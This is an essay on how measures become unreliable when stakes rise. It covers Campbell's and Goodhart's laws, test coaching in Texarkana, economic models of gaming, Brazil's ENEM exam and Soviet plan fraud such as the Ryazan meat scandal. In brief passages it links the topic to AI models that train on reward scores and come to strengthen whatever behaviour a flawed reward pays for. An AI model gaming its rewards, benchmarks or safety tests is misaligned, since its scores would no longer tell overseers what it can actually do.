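# High stakes as a trigger for gaming: what happens when a measure starts to matter

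## What Campbell's and Goodhart's laws say about stakes

A measure is any number that people use in place of something harder to observe, such as a test score for learning or a crime rate for public safety. Gaming a measure means raising the number, legally or illegally, without a matching improvement in what it stands for. Many measures work tolerably for years and then become unreliable, and the usual explanation is that somebody attached money, jobs or punishment to them. There are examples among teachers, police officers, factory managers and bank staff. AI developers now face a version of the problem, since they train models on reward scores and judge them by benchmarks and safety tests. Campbell's law and Goodhart's law, both from the mid-1970s, are the standard statements of the idea. People quote them interchangeably, but they differ on what makes a measure unreliable.

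In *Assessing the Impact of Planned Social Change* (1976), the American social psychologist Donald Campbell based his version of the law on a comparison between Chicago's vote totals and its census figures. Elaborate precautions protected the voting, while the census had only a few, which were easy to evade. Yet people in the region trusted the census and distrusted the vote totals, even though the census undercounted young Black men. Campbell thought they were right, because votes had always affected jobs, money and power, so people had always tried to corrupt them. Until shortly before he wrote, politicians had hardly used the census, and for decades they had neglected even the constitutional requirement to redraw electoral districts after each count.

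On this account, the two differ in their stakes, meaning how much a person or organisation gains or loses depending on the measure. The undercount is an example of a latent flaw, a weakness in a measure that does little harm while little depends on it. Few decisions rested on the census, and nobody stood to gain by making the undercount worse.

The comparison is weak evidence, though, because it covers only two measures, and they differ in many other ways. One of those differences is a problem for Campbell's argument. Losing candidates have a strong reason to look for stuffed ballot boxes, but hardly anyone had a reason to look for padded census returns, so the census may owe some of its good reputation to a lack of checking.

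### Two laws, and what they rest on

Campbell drew two "pessimistic laws" from cases like this, and most quotations run them together. The first is that the more people use a social indicator to make decisions, "the more subject it will be to corruption pressures". The second is that heavier use also makes the indicator more likely to "distort and corrupt the social processes it is intended to monitor". One effect can occur without the other. A clerk who fakes a figure corrupts the indicator but may leave the work itself unchanged.

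Police clearance rates, the share of crimes that a force solves, show both kinds of damage. Campbell, drawing on a 1966 book by Jerome Skolnick, wrote that some American police departments came under heavy administrative and public pressure when the rate was low. One kind of damage affected only the indicator. Officers could leave a citizen's complaint unrecorded, or delay recording it until they had solved the crime, and this was hard to detect because there was no independent record of complaints.

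The damage to justice came through plea bargaining, in which a prosecutor and a prisoner agree on a charge and a punishment in return for a guilty plea. A burglar caught in the act could get a lighter sentence by confessing to more unsolved burglaries, because every confession improved the clearance rate. Skolnick believed that many of these burglars were confessing to crimes they had not committed. Once a false confession cleared a burglary, the police had no further reason to look for whoever had committed it.

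Campbell's evidence is, as he said, "predominantly anecdotal". He took most of his cases from other people's reports and picked them because something had gone wrong. They include Soviet nail factories and the American "body count" in Vietnam. The military had introduced the body count as a conservative, verifiable replacement for casualty estimates that nobody believed. Commanders then used it to rate individual battalions, which gave units a new goal of having bodies to count. Campbell also explained Lieutenant Calley's part in the My Lai massacre this way, but a single paragraph is too little support for that claim. His cases show that heavy use sometimes corrupts a measure, but they can't show how often, because he did not survey heavily used measures and count how many remained uncorrupted.

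### The Texarkana contracts

The school case is better because it is fairly clear what changed. Around 1970, American school districts were trying out performance contracts. Hall and Stucker's *Performance Contracting in Education* (1971) describes how a district hired an outside contractor to teach a selected group of pupils and paid according to their measured achievement. Nearly 100 districts used such contracts for reading or mathematics. The Shanker Institute's *Performance Contracting* (1971) gives a sample rate of $100 for each pupil who made a year's progress in reading within one semester, and nothing for a pupil who fell short. The federal government ran its own experiment in the 1970–71 school year. According to a federal audit, the GAO's *Evaluation of the Office of Economic Opportunity's Performance Contracting Experiment*, it involved six firms, 18 districts and about 27,000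 pupils, at an estimated cost of $6 million.

In Texarkana, on the border of Texas and Arkansas, contractors used teaching machines and individualised lessons to teach children who had fallen behind. Their pay depended on how much each child's score rose on an achievement test. An outside evaluator discovered that the contractors were teaching the answers to specific items on the final test.

The contractors argued that the agreed goal was a higher score on that one test, and that they had produced it. Most people found this scandalous, but the argument had some merit, because the schools had signed a contract for test scores when they wanted children who could read. It was also unclear where coaching became cheating. Campbell noted that people were still arguing over whether a contractor could drill pupils on similar items taken from other tests.

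Campbell concluded that achievement tests may well be good indicators "under conditions of normal teaching aimed at general competence", but that they lose their value once the score becomes the goal of the teaching. Any test covers a very large subject with only a few dozen questions, so anyone who knows the questions can raise the score without teaching the subject. This does no harm while teachers have no reason to act on it, but the contract in Texarkana gave them a reason.

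Even here, more than the stakes changed, because outside firms had taken over the teaching and evidently knew what was on the test. A useful comparison would be a school that gave its regular teachers the test items without a bonus, but Campbell had no such school.

### Goodhart's law and the British money supply

Goodhart's law comes from monetary policy, and its original setting did not involve cheating. In 1971 the Bank of England adopted a new approach in which it dropped its ceilings on bank lending and the big clearing banks gave up their agreements on interest rates. The Bank's economists had already used 1960s data to fit equations relating the amount of money people held to incomes, prices and interest rates, and one of the economists had judged such equations good enough to guide policy.

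The equations stopped working after the reform. In *The demand for money in the United Kingdom*, a 1974 Bank research paper, Hacche tested them on the next ten quarters. The equation for broad money (M3), which includes interest-bearing deposits, predicted too little growth in nine of them. In eight, the error was more than twice the equation's standard error, which is its typical error over the years the Bank had fitted it to. The equation for narrow money had errors that large in only two quarters. Hacche mainly attributed the failure to a change in the banks' behaviour. Free to compete, they bid for large deposits and issued certificates of deposit in their own names, which made interest-bearing money more attractive to hold. Adding the interest rate on those certificates to the equation made the growth of M3 easier to explain.

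Charles Goodhart, an economist at the Bank, summed up this sort of experience at a conference in Sydney in 1975. "Any observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse", he proposed, "once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes." His later encyclopedia entry, *Goodhart's law* (2018), explains that central banks in several countries had begun to use monetary targets, and each tended to choose the monetary aggregate with the steadiest past relation to national income. By 1975 many of those relations had broken down. The oil shock and the inflation of 1973–74 would have disturbed some of them anyway, but Goodhart was struck that the worst breakdowns seemed to be in the aggregates the banks had chosen.

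Chance can explain part of that pattern. When a central bank picks the aggregate with the steadiest record, some of that steadiness is luck, which tends not to last whether or not anybody sets a target. Goodhart does not try to separate this effect from the effect of targeting, but he never claimed much for the law. He called it a "humorous, throwaway line" based on some limited observation, and was surprised when people began to use it seriously.

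Goodhart's law also covers more than gaming. Steele (1999), in *What is Goodhart's Law?*, explains it with wedding rings. Ring sales in April correlate with weddings in June and with births a year or so later. If a government that wants fewer births restricts the sale of rings, couples marry without them and have children as before. The correlation was real, but it collapses as soon as the government uses it to try to reduce births, even though nobody has cheated or even changed their plans much. Gaming is the narrower case in which people who stand to gain from the number act to change it.

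Goodhart did see that case, and he added a point missing from Campbell's laws. Authorities that have set a target also have a stake in the result, because they want to show that they have met it. If they notice that the people they regulate are manipulating the outcome, they may let it continue so that they can claim a success.

### Strathern's wording, and how the three differ

The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern wrote the sentence that most people know as Goodhart's law: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." It appears in *'Improving ratings'* (1997), a paper on the auditing of British universities. Her version is better written than Goodhart's but cruder, because it leaves out his mention of pressure and any hint that the damage comes in degrees. Her next sentence, which hardly anyone quotes, does include degrees. *A New Morality of Attainment (Goodhart's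 Law)* reproduces it. The more people come to expect a given examination performance, she wrote, "the poorer it becomes as a discriminator of individual performances". Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, remark that people have applied the law so broadly that its meaning may now be ambiguous.

The three versions differ on what makes a measure unreliable. Campbell says that the more people use a measure to make decisions, the more corrupted it becomes. Goodhart says the problem arises when somebody puts pressure on the measure in order to control something. In Strathern's famous sentence, the measure only has to become a target, meaning that someone is told to reach a certain level of it.

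Two cases show that this difference matters. By 1986 the British government had a target for M3 that few people took seriously. The Spectator's *Lawgiver returns* (1986) joked that M3 would now become "as good as gold" by Goodhart's law, since nobody would pay the slightest attention to the target. The joke makes no sense on Strathern's wording, because M3 was a target and should have been ruined. It is perfectly logical on Goodhart's wording, and it fits Campbell's law too. The Chicago vote is the opposite case. The stakes were enormous, but no ward had a quota of votes to deliver, at least officially, so Campbell's law applies directly while Strathern's sentence hardly applies.

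None of the three has a word for how far a target lies above what honest effort can achieve, which we can call target tension. For example, two police chiefs whose forces both honestly solve 28% of their crimes might both lose their jobs if they miss their targets. If one has to reach 30% and the other 60%, the stakes are the same, but the second chief has a much stronger reason to start discarding crime reports. When governments and companies raise the stakes, they often raise the target in the same announcement, which makes it hard to tell afterwards which change caused the harm.

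### Four kinds of gaming

The things people do to a number fall into four rough kinds, and Campbell has an example of each:

- Shifting effort towards what the measure picks up: the Texarkana contractors taught test items in place of the subject.
- Choosing whom to count: staff at an employment office whose bosses rated them on placements worked on the easiest cases and neglected the people who most needed help, a tactic known as "creaming".
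- Altering records: during President Nixon's crackdown on crime, police moved offences into less serious categories.
- Inventing results: burglars confessed to burglaries they had not committed, and the police counted the cases as solved.

Shifting effort and choosing whom to count often break no rule, and people can do either without thinking of themselves as dishonest, whereas altering records and inventing results require somebody to lie. For example, Campbell passes on a rumour about remedial teaching in which a programme takes only the pupils who scored lowest on a first test. Some of them were having a bad day, so the group's average rises on a second test even if the teaching did nothing.

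The same employment office also shows that changing the measure may not fix the problem. When managers rated staff by the number of cases they handled, staff conducted quick, useless interviews. Rating them by placements led to the creaming.

### The claim under test

The strongest claim these cases support is that a measure's flaws are there from the start, but people live with them until rising stakes give somebody a reason to exploit them. This could be wrong if people were gaming the measure just as much before the stakes rose and nobody was checking, or if a measure can take on high stakes and stay sound.

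Campbell supplies a candidate for the second. He lists the American cost-of-living index among the indicators that were already a regular part of political decision-making, but also names it, along with the census, as relatively immune to distortion. By his law, it should have been distorted. He doesn't explain why it wasn't, but recommends studying how such indicators are organised. He also wants to build in watchdogs, such as the outside evaluator in Texarkana, and to use several imperfect indicators at once, though he admits that at least one earlier writer doubted this would help.

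One likely reason the cost-of-living index is protected from gaming is that the Bureau of Labor Statistics produces it, rather than the people who gain or lose by it. Police forces, by contrast, write their own crime records, and the Texarkana contractors taught the children whose scores set their pay. If this separation is what protects the index, high stakes supply only the motive for gaming, and a flaw in a measure goes unexploited until the people with that motive can also influence the number.

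## How higher stakes can make a measure less informative

A person who could game a measure has to weigh the gain against the personal burden, such as effort or a bad conscience, and the expected penalty, which is the chance of detection multiplied by the penalty. Suppose a teacher could alter pupils' answer sheets with a personal burden of 5, a 10% chance of detection and a penalty of 50, all in the same units. The expected penalty is 10% of 50, which is 5, so the teacher would benefit overall once the gain is more than 10.

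This one teacher leaves the sheets alone at a gain of 9 but alters them at 11, a small increase in the stakes. Anyone who watched her only as the gain rose from 0 to 9 would have concluded that incentives had no effect on her.

Across a whole school system, cheating rises gradually because some teachers are much more reluctant to change answers than others. If their reluctance ranges evenly from 0 to 20 and everyone runs the same risk, nobody alters answers until the gain passes 5. A quarter of teachers do it at 10, half at 15 and all of them at 25. In practice, reluctance is probably less evenly spread. If most teachers are about equally reluctant, a district could raise its bonuses several times without trouble and then see much more cheating after the next small increase.

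The gain from gaming depends on both the stakes and how much gaming raises the chance of earning the reward. Suppose a teacher has a 90% chance of earning a bonus of 100 honestly and a 95% chance if she cheats. Cheating gains her only 5 on average, so she doesn't do it. If the district raises the target until her chances are 20% honestly and 60% by cheating, the gain rises to 40. A harder target can therefore trigger gaming even when the bonus stays the same. If the target is so high that even cheating won't reach it, the gain falls back to almost nothing.

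Higher stakes can also bring closer checking. If the district doubles both the penalty and the chance of detection, the expected penalty rises from 5 to 20 and the teacher's threshold from 10 to 25. If the bonus doubles at the same time, her gain rises from 11 to 22, which is below the new threshold, so she stays honest under the higher stakes.

### When people differ in how well they game

How many people game a measure is a separate question from how much they harm it. The economists Frankel and Kartik (2019), in *Muddled Information*, model people who differ in their natural action, meaning what they would do if nobody were judging them, and in their gaming ability, meaning how easily they can raise the result. A student might have high gaming ability because of a talent for exams, rich parents who pay for coaching, or few scruples.

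A simplified version of the model is:

score = natural performance + b × gaming ability

Here b is the strength of the pressure to game, which rises with the stakes. Suppose natural performance has a standard deviation of 10 points, gaming ability has a standard deviation of 1, and the two are independent. The variance of the scores (the square of their standard deviation) is then 100 + b².

| b | Variance from natural performance | Variance from gaming ability | Share from natural performance | Pairs in the right order |
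|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 0 | 100% | 100% |
| 5 | 100 | 25 | 80% | 85% |
| 10 | 100 | 100 | 50% | 75% |
| 20 | 100 | 400 | 20% | 65% |

The last column shows the chance that, of two people picked at random, the one with the better natural performance also has the higher score. It assumes that both traits follow a bell curve. A coin toss would give 50%. Suppose Ana is naturally 10 points better than Ben, but Ben has one more unit of gaming ability. Ana leads by 5 points when b is 5, they tie when b is 10, and Ben leads by 10 points when b is 20.

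The damage comes entirely from differences in gaming ability. If everyone had a gaming ability of 3, a b of 10 would add 30 points to every score. Scores would be severely inflated, but Ana would still be 10 points ahead of Ben, and a university that admitted the top hundred applicants would admit the same people. (The economist Alec Nove's "law of equal cheating" applies similar reasoning to growth rates in Soviet output statistics.) A fixed pass mark of 60 would fail, though, because someone with a natural score of 35 would now score 65 and pass. Ball's *Scoring Strategic Agents* (2019) extends the point to scores that combine several features of a person: when people differ in their ability to distort a feature, nobody can distinguish a good candidate from a weaker one who is better at distorting it.

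The average amount of inflation is a poor guide to how much information a measure has lost. If an audit measure shows that scores are 30 points too high on average, the ranking could still be perfect, or it could be close to useless.

### What happens when observers discount the score

In the simplified version, the people who read the scores don't react to gaming. In Frankel and Kartik's model, they know that people game the score, so they give it less weight. This makes each extra point less valuable, so people game less, which makes the score more trustworthy. The model describes the point at which these reactions settle.

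The economists' follow-up paper, *Improving Information from Manipulable Data* (2019), gives a worked example. Each extra point brings a person the same reward but is harder to gain than the one before, so everyone stops at some level of gaming. That level is proportional to their gaming ability, the stakes and the weight observers put on the score. In the example, the weight settles at about 0.68, so observers treat someone who scores 10 points above average as about 6.8 points better than average.

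The example corresponds to the row of the table where b is 10. If observers took scores at face value, natural performance would account for half of the variance. Because they discount scores, b falls to about 6.8 and the share rises to 68%. With stakes ten times as high, the same equation gives a weight of 0.2, so b is 20 and the share is only 20%. Without discounting, b would have been 100 and the share about 1%. Discounting therefore prevents much of the loss of information, but higher stakes still leave observers knowing less about natural performance. They can allow for the average amount of gaming, but they can't tell how much of Ben's score comes from it.

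Frankel and Kartik also show that observers would do better if they committed in advance to relying on the score less than seems sensible. In the example, the best weight is about 0.59. People then game less, and natural performance accounts for about 74% of the variance. The commitment is hard to keep because an observer who has the scores would like to raise the weight to 0.74. It is even harder to keep in a competitive market, where a bank that deliberately underused credit scores would lose out to banks that didn't.

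These results assume that observers care only about natural performance. That is doubtful for school tests, since someone who prepares well for an exam may also prepare well for later exams at university. Frankel and Kartik point this out and show that their advice can reverse if observers care enough about gaming ability.

### A test in Brazil

In *Stakes and Signals*, Reyes, Riehl and Xu (2024) found a case in which similar students took the same exam at different stakes. The Brazilian government created the exam, the ENEM, in 1998 to inform the public about the quality of high schools, and it attached no money to schools' results. In 2009 the education ministry redesigned the exam so that the federal universities, which are prestigious and free, could use it for admissions. Until then each university had set its own entrance exam, and each chose when to switch. Some switched immediately,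 while others waited five years or more.

About 81% of federal university students came from the state where they studied, so how much the ENEM mattered to a student depended largely on the state and the year. Universities in São Paulo adopted it at once, but most in Minas Gerais didn't until 2013. Reyes and colleagues compared the change in scores where universities had switched with the change over the same years where they had not yet switched. They used about 2.5 million final-year students from 3,276 schools that took part in the exam throughout, so that the many new candidates would not distort the comparison. At these schools, the switch had no significant effect on how many students took the exam or on their parents' education or income.

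If a state's federal universities went from not using the ENEM to using it for every place, private school students' scores rose by about 0.10 standard deviations, while public school students' scores did not change significantly. This widened the gap between the two groups, already 1.23 standard deviations, by 0.11. The gap between higher- and lower-income students widened by 0.09. These effects are modest, but an extra 0.11 would move a student from the cutoff for a mid-ranked federal programme to that of one at the 58th percentile.

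Coaching probably explains part of this. The gap between public schools and private schools whose curriculum was built around entrance exams widened by 0.18. Most public school students also had less to gain, because they scored so far below the cutoffs that a slightly better result would not have got them in.

If the coaching had merely muddled the scores, they should have become worse at predicting how students did later. For college outcomes they became better:

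| Outcome | Correlation with scores at low stakes | Estimated change at full adoption |
|---|---|---|
| Enrolling in any college | 0.372 | +0.036 |
| Earning a degree by 2019 | 0.257 | +0.033 |
| Staying in college for three years | 0.142 | +0.033 |
| Finishing a programme within five years | 0.071 | +0.044 |
| Hourly wage | 0.200 | +0.046 |
| Logarithm of hourly wage | 0.362 | −0.029 |

The results for staying in college and finishing also held among students on the same programme, so they are not simply due to high scorers getting into better programmes. The wage results point in opposite directions, and Reyes and colleagues call them inconclusive. They had wages for only about a quarter of the students, many of whom were still studying. Even the clear improvements are small in absolute terms, with scores going from explaining about 2% of the variation in who stayed for three years to about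 3%.

### How the gap and the accuracy can both grow

Both findings make sense if gaming ability is useful at college. Suppose that success at college depends on natural performance plus 5 times gaming ability, with the same standard deviations as before. The correlation between score and success is then 0.89 when b is 0, because the score leaves out gaming ability. It rises to 1 when b is 5, then falls to 0.95 when b is 10 and 0.80 when b is 20. Raising the stakes a little therefore makes the score more informative, but raising them a lot makes it less informative than it was at the start. If gaming ability is more common among rich students, the score gap between rich and poor students keeps widening as b rises.

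The exam answers suggest that students did learn something useful. Private school students improved relative to public school students in all seven areas of mathematics, with the largest gain in proportions and the smallest in algebra. Across subjects, they tended to gain most on the skills that best predicted who would stay in college. Coaching like that in Texarkana would not produce this pattern, which means much of what the Brazilian students did was not gaming.

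Scores may also have become better at predicting graduation because they reflected family money more closely, since money pays for coaching and also helps students stay in college. When Reyes and colleagues controlled for private schooling, race and family background, the improvement in prediction shrank by 37% for staying three years and by 60% for finishing within five. Comparing students within the same high school removed more than 80% of the improvement for college persistence and degree completion. Much of the new information was therefore about which high school a student had attended, which a university could have got from the application form.

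The study is also a weaker test of Frankel and Kartik's model than it appears. Ambitious students had always prepared for a high-stakes entrance exam, and when the universities switched exams, schools and coaching companies mainly changed which one they prepared students for. The new exam was closer to the school curriculum, so students may have learned more from the same amount of coaching. Some students may also have tried harder once the result mattered to them, but the data can't show whether they did. In the model, performance at zero stakes is the truth that gaming obscures, but scores on a low-stakes exam partly reflect how willing students are to make an effort.

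Even so, the study is good evidence that raising the stakes doesn't have to make a measure less informative. It covers an exam in which the main legal way to get a better score was to study, and the students did not mark their own papers. A police force that writes its own crime records, however, has easier ways to improve its figures than reducing crime.

### When a less gameable measure attracts more gaming

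*Paying for Quality vs. Paying for Rank* (Gans and Kominers, 2026) shows that making a measure harder to game can backfire when the score sets a price, such as a wage or the terms of a loan. If most of the variation in a score comes from gaming, lenders largely ignore it, so there is little reason to game it. A partial improvement makes lenders trust the score again, and their trust can grow faster than the opportunities for gaming shrink.

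Suppose an hour of gaming adds 2 points to a credit score. Lenders know that only 20% of the variation in scores reflects real creditworthiness, so they give a borrower 0.2 units of benefit per point, which makes the hour worth 0.4 units. A reform then halves the effect of gaming, so that an hour adds only 1 point. The variance due to gaming falls to a quarter of its former size, real creditworthiness now accounts for 50% of the variation, and lenders give 0.5 units per point. The hour is now worth 0.5 units, so borrowers have more reason to game than before. If a second reform halves the effect again, an hour adds half a point, lenders give 0.8 units per point, and the value of the hour returns to its original 0.4 units.

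According to Gans and Kominers, this never happens when the score decides who gets a fixed number of places. The university fills its places from the top of the list down, whether or not it believes the scores, so a more trustworthy exam doesn't make a high rank more valuable. Making the exam less gameable therefore always reduces the average amount of gaming. With ranking, however, discounting no longer protects the measure, because a university that multiplies every applicant's score by 0.68 still admits the same people.

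### Losing to people who game

In all these models, people game more because the reward for it has grown. A measure can also deteriorate because people who won't game it drop out. Braganza (2019) simulated this in *Proxyeconomics, the inevitable corruption of proxy-based competition* with 100 competitors, who might be scientists judged by their publication counts. Each competitor has some talent and a way of working that lies between serving only the measure and serving only the real goal, and chooses how hard to work in every round. In the main runs, anyone below a cutoff on the measure has a 10% chance of being eliminated each round. A newcomer replaces each eliminated competitor and copies the way of working of someone above the cutoff, with small random changes.

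In the main version, the measure is fairly good, since work aimed purely at the goal improves the measure about 71% as fast as work aimed purely at the measure. A competitor who cares only about the goal needs about 1.4 times as much effort to get the same measured result. The burden of effort rises with the square of effort, so this competitor bears twice the burden, and only someone with twice the talent could avoid the extra burden. Talent in the simulation averages 10 with a standard deviation of 1, so almost nobody has that advantage.

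When only the bottom 10% were at risk, competitors who favored the real goal survived by working harder and contributed an unusual amount to it. When the bottom 90% were at risk, they were the most likely to give up, even if they were talented. Some of the losers were doing more for the real goal than many of the winners.

In the basic version, the population changes because newcomers copy whoever scores well, without anyone deciding to start gaming the measure. Training an AI model on a flawed reward similarly strengthens whatever behaviour earns the reward. Appealing to people's honesty would not stop this, because the people who leave are the honest ones.

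In Braganza's simulation, raising the stakes through more intense competition mainly made corruption reach its final level sooner. That level depended on how closely the measure reflected the goal and how much people cared about the goal for its own sake. If real institutions behave like this, a measure under mild competition could eventually become as corrupt as one under fierce competition, so a few years with little gaming after its introduction would be poor evidence that it was safe. But Braganza chose the simulation's rules, including that the measure alone decides who survives. At least a tenth of the competitors were always at risk, so the result does not extend to a measure like the old American census, which threatened hardly anybody's career.

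## Soviet production targets

From the end of the 1920s, a Soviet factory director's pay and career depended on how the factory's reported output compared with its plan. The Politburo, the Communist Party's top committee, set the overall priorities. Planners turned these into quotas for ministries and regions, which divided them among factories and farms. The quota was usually a sum in rubles in industry, construction and transport, and a weight or volume for food and timber.

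Soviet directors lost the same bonus whether they missed the plan narrowly or by a wide margin. *Forging Success* (Harrison, 2010) cites figures from Joseph Berliner, an economist who interviewed émigrés from Soviet industry. A director whose monthly output was 1% below plan lost a bonus worth 20–50% of basic salary, and as much as 200% in some cases. Suppose a director had a salary of 1,000 rubles and a 30% bonus. Raising output from 90% to 99% of the plan would earn nothing extra, but reaching 100% would earn 300 rubles.

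Other managers also gained when the plan was met, so a director who missed it let them down too. Repeated failure could lead to reprimands, a transfer and lasting career damage. Granick (1978) models Soviet managers as maximising their lifetime earnings. This assumption is useful because the report that was best for this month's bonus could hurt the manager in later years.

### The ratchet

The conflict came from the ratchet, the planners' practice of basing each new target on the last reported result. Suppose a factory has a plan of 100 units and could make 115. If the director reports 115, the next plan may also be 115, and the team will then lose its bonus if materials arrive late. If the director holds output to 101, the next plan is about 101 and the factory keeps its spare capacity.

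The ratchet therefore gave strong factories a reason to hide their capacity, while weak ones had a reason to overstate their output to earn the bonus. Even managers who lied seldom claimed much more than the plan. In 16 fraud cases where Harrison found the figure, the lowest claim was 100% of plan and the median was 100.9%, although the state paid generously for exceeding the plan. Harrison attributes this to the ratchet. Managers may also have been cautious, since a claim of 100.9% earned the bonus and was less likely to attract attention than a claim of 130%.

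### Nails, shoes and heavy machines

*The problem of "success indicators" in Soviet industry* (Nove, 1958) examines how the unit in which planners counted output affected what factories made. In the standard example, which Campbell also used, a nail factory makes huge numbers of tiny nails when planners count them, and a few enormous ones when planners switch to weight.

The story of the Soviet nail factory is at least partly satire. In 1954 the Soviet humour magazine *Krokodil* printed a cartoon of a gigantic nail hanging from cranes. A worker asks who needs it, and an official replies that this doesn't matter because the factory has fulfilled its plan. In 1957 *Newsweek* reported something similar as fact. A factory at Kuibyshev, on the Volga, supposedly made only small nails under a quota by number, only large ones under a quota by weight, and never medium ones. This is plausible, but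 the report appeared three years after the cartoon, and there seems to be no factory record to confirm it.

Other examples have better support. A chemical-equipment factory in Tambov avoided switching to better models, which were lighter, because planners measured its output by weight. Counting items instead favoured small ones. A shoe factory reportedly made 100,000 pairs of boys' shoes because small shoes allowed it to get more pairs out of its allotted leather. Transport firms with targets in tonne-kilometres did best by carrying heavy goods a long way.

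Soviet planners measured output in rubles to put different goods on a common scale, but this rewarded the use of expensive materials. *Prices, Planners, and Producers* reports that planners used the "unchanged prices of 1926/27" between 1928 and 1950. A machine invented in 1935 had no 1926 price, so somebody had to assign one, and its maker gained if that price was high. In 1952, a furniture factory exploited prices more simply, by reporting its output at provisional prices higher than the ones the authorities later confirmed.

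Most of these managers could meet the literal terms of the plan without lying. The authorities knew about the problem and even allowed jokes about it. Time described a *Krokodil* cover on which a man at a water pump fills milk cans labelled "100% fulfilled". Such jokes are good evidence that readers recognised the practice, but they can't show how much of Soviet output it affected.

### Reserves, rushes and unfinished flats

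Supplies often failed to arrive, and planners could raise a quota without warning. Managers protected themselves by keeping extra materials, equipment and workers. They had to hide these reserves because keeping them was illegal and because planners who knew about them would have ordered the factory to use them. A textile factory near Vladimir met its 1952 plan with equipment that was not in the plan, and a cotton farm in Uzbekistan overstated its yields by planting undeclared land.

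A manager without reserves could count output from the next month toward the current month's plan. Berliner's interviewees called this "prolonging the day" and said it happened frequently. Harrison found a wartime example at a tank factory in Chelyabinsk. On 31 August 1943 the factory reported that it had fulfilled its August plan, but it didn't finish until 15 September. By the end of September it still had 44% of that month's plan to complete, and the regional party secretary told the director to make up the difference by 5 October. On 2 October the factory reported 100.3% for September, but it needed until 15 October to reach the quota, and it reported no output for the first two weeks of October.

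None of the tanks were made up, but the factory began both September and October about two weeks behind. The scheme probably collapsed because it won the factory third prize in a national competition between factories. The minister congratulated the director, and the workers, who knew they had not earned the prize, began to grumble.

Builders also finished on time by lowering quality. In Chelyabinsk, they completed more than half of the 1960 housing plan in December, as they had in the two previous years. In the last days of the year, city leaders accepted 36 apartment blocks that lacked such things as floors, plaster, water and heating. Some had no roofs. Repairs to the housing added in 1959 had already cost 11 million rubles, and the city executive had shared a million-ruble bonus for that year's construction.

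### What the archives added

Berliner, Granick and Nove had to work from émigrés' accounts and the censored Soviet press. They and other Western researchers generally concluded that small deceptions were widespread but large ones were rare. Berliner's interviewees said that inventing a figure was "a great crime and was rarely risked". A former ministry official told later researchers that no serious person falsified reports, because "everyone is checking up all the time."

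Harrison tested this against court and party records that became available after the Soviet period. The records concern *pripiski* (literally "add-ons"), output that existed only in reports. Reporting it was a crime because state plans had the force of law. The court records cover 59 of the 160 trials in a short crackdown that followed a secret decree of July 1946. The 59 trials had 163 defendants and concerned offences committed between 1943 and 1947. The party records cover 88 cases from 1943 to 1962 in which Communist Party investigators considered the fraud proven and accused 454 people.

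Many of these frauds were large. Where the records allow a comparison, false output averaged 25% of the plan in the trials and 22% in the party cases, based on only 10 and 29 cases. The average loss to the state was about 124,000 rubles in the trials and 1.7 million in the party cases. A few enormous frauds raise these averages, and the medians were 20,000 and 329,000 rubles. The average monthly wage at the time was between about 570 and 1,000 rubles.

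### Why most methods needed accomplices

A shortage of goods is hard to hide from the people waiting for them. Harrison (2016), in *pripiski (plan fraud)*, gives the example of a steelworks that reports 100 tons and delivers 70. Its customer is 30 tons short and may miss its own plan, so it has good reason to complain. The fraud works only if the customer signs for the missing 30 tons.

Customers often did sign. They needed the supplier's goodwill and could expect worse treatment if they complained. Superiors had their own reasons to help, because party officials and ministries won promotion by reporting that everyone below them had met the plan. Harrison ranks the common methods from the lowest risk of exposure to the highest:

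| Method | What the manager did | Who had to stay quiet | Party cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden reserves | Met the quota from undeclared stocks, workers or land | Insiders | 5 |
| Unfinished work | Counted next month's output in this month's report | Insiders and the buyer | 21 |
| Simple fraud | Delivered substandard goods or invented work | Insiders and the buyer | 15 |
| Joint schemes | Sold goods that did not exist, or sold the same goods twice | Farms, buyers, shops and local officials | 23 |

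Another 31 cases did not fit a category, and some cases involved more than one method. Hiding reserves was the safest method because no outsider had to know. In all five cases of hidden reserves, investigators found out only because the manager was also breaking other rules and an insider complained.

Joint schemes were almost entirely agricultural. In November 1960, farms in the Ovruch district of Ukraine sold the state 2,000 tons of potatoes for delivery the following spring. The state office paid 340 rubles a ton, or 680,000 rubles. In spring the potatoes were gone, so the farms bought them back on paper at the retail price of 700 rubles a ton, or 1.4 million. Officially, the farms had met their potato plan and the state office had made its profit, but the farms had lost 720,000 rubles and workers in eastern Ukraine had not received the potatoes.

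Other farms counted real food twice. In 1958, officials in the Krasny Kholm district had a dozen farms pool their cash and send agents to buy dairy products in Moscow, Leningrad and nearby towns. The farms then delivered these products to the state as their own. The operation yielded only about 1.5 tons towards a plan of 38.4 tons, which shows how much trouble people would take to meet the last few per cent of a target.

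### Ryazan's three plans of meat

The most famous of these frauds took place in Ryazan, a farming region southeast of Moscow. Gorlizki (2013), in *Scandal in Riazan*, reconstructed it from party archives. Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, wanted the country to catch up with the United States in meat production, which meant roughly tripling it. Ryazan had delivered 48,400 tons in 1958, and its formal quota for 1959 was 51,000. At the end of 1958 the regional party conference pledged 75,000. One of Khrushchev's trusted officials then arrived and asked the region to raise the pledge to 150,000, supposedly at Khrushchev's request.

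The region's party leader, Aleksei Larionov, agreed. Within days the pledge was on the front page of *Pravda*, the party's national newspaper, and in February Khrushchev came to Ryazan to praise it. The pledge raised both the target and the stakes, since Larionov's standing with Khrushchev now depended on the number. He passed the pressure down. Officials telephoned district leaders at night to demand hundreds of tons of meat by morning. One letter writer said that objecting would have meant signing your own resignation.

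In December 1959 Ryazan announced that it had delivered 150,000 tons. Investigators later broke the figure down:

| What Ryazan counted | Tons |
|---|---|
| Meat the region had really supplied | about 60,000 |
| Meat and cattle bought elsewhere, including in Moscow shops | 39,500 |
| Cattle counted now but left on the farms to fatten | 31,200 |
| Meat that existed only on receipts | 16,800 |

Buying meat was legal but added nothing to the country's supply. The government had also permitted farms to count cattle before delivering them, but some farms counted the same weight twice and others reported animals that didn't exist. Falsifying receipts was the most dangerous method, because shops, farms, accountants and state buyers all had to agree on the same story. Gorlizki thinks the official figure for false receipts is too low.

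The region's real output of 60,000 tons would have beaten the formal quota by about 18%, although the region achieved it partly by slaughtering animals it needed for later years. The same output would have fallen 15,000 tons short of the pledge of 75,000, a gap Larionov could have covered with legal purchases. It fell 90,000 tons short of the pledge of 150,000. This is a clear case of target tension, because the same output would have been a success, a manageable shortfall or a disaster depending on the target.

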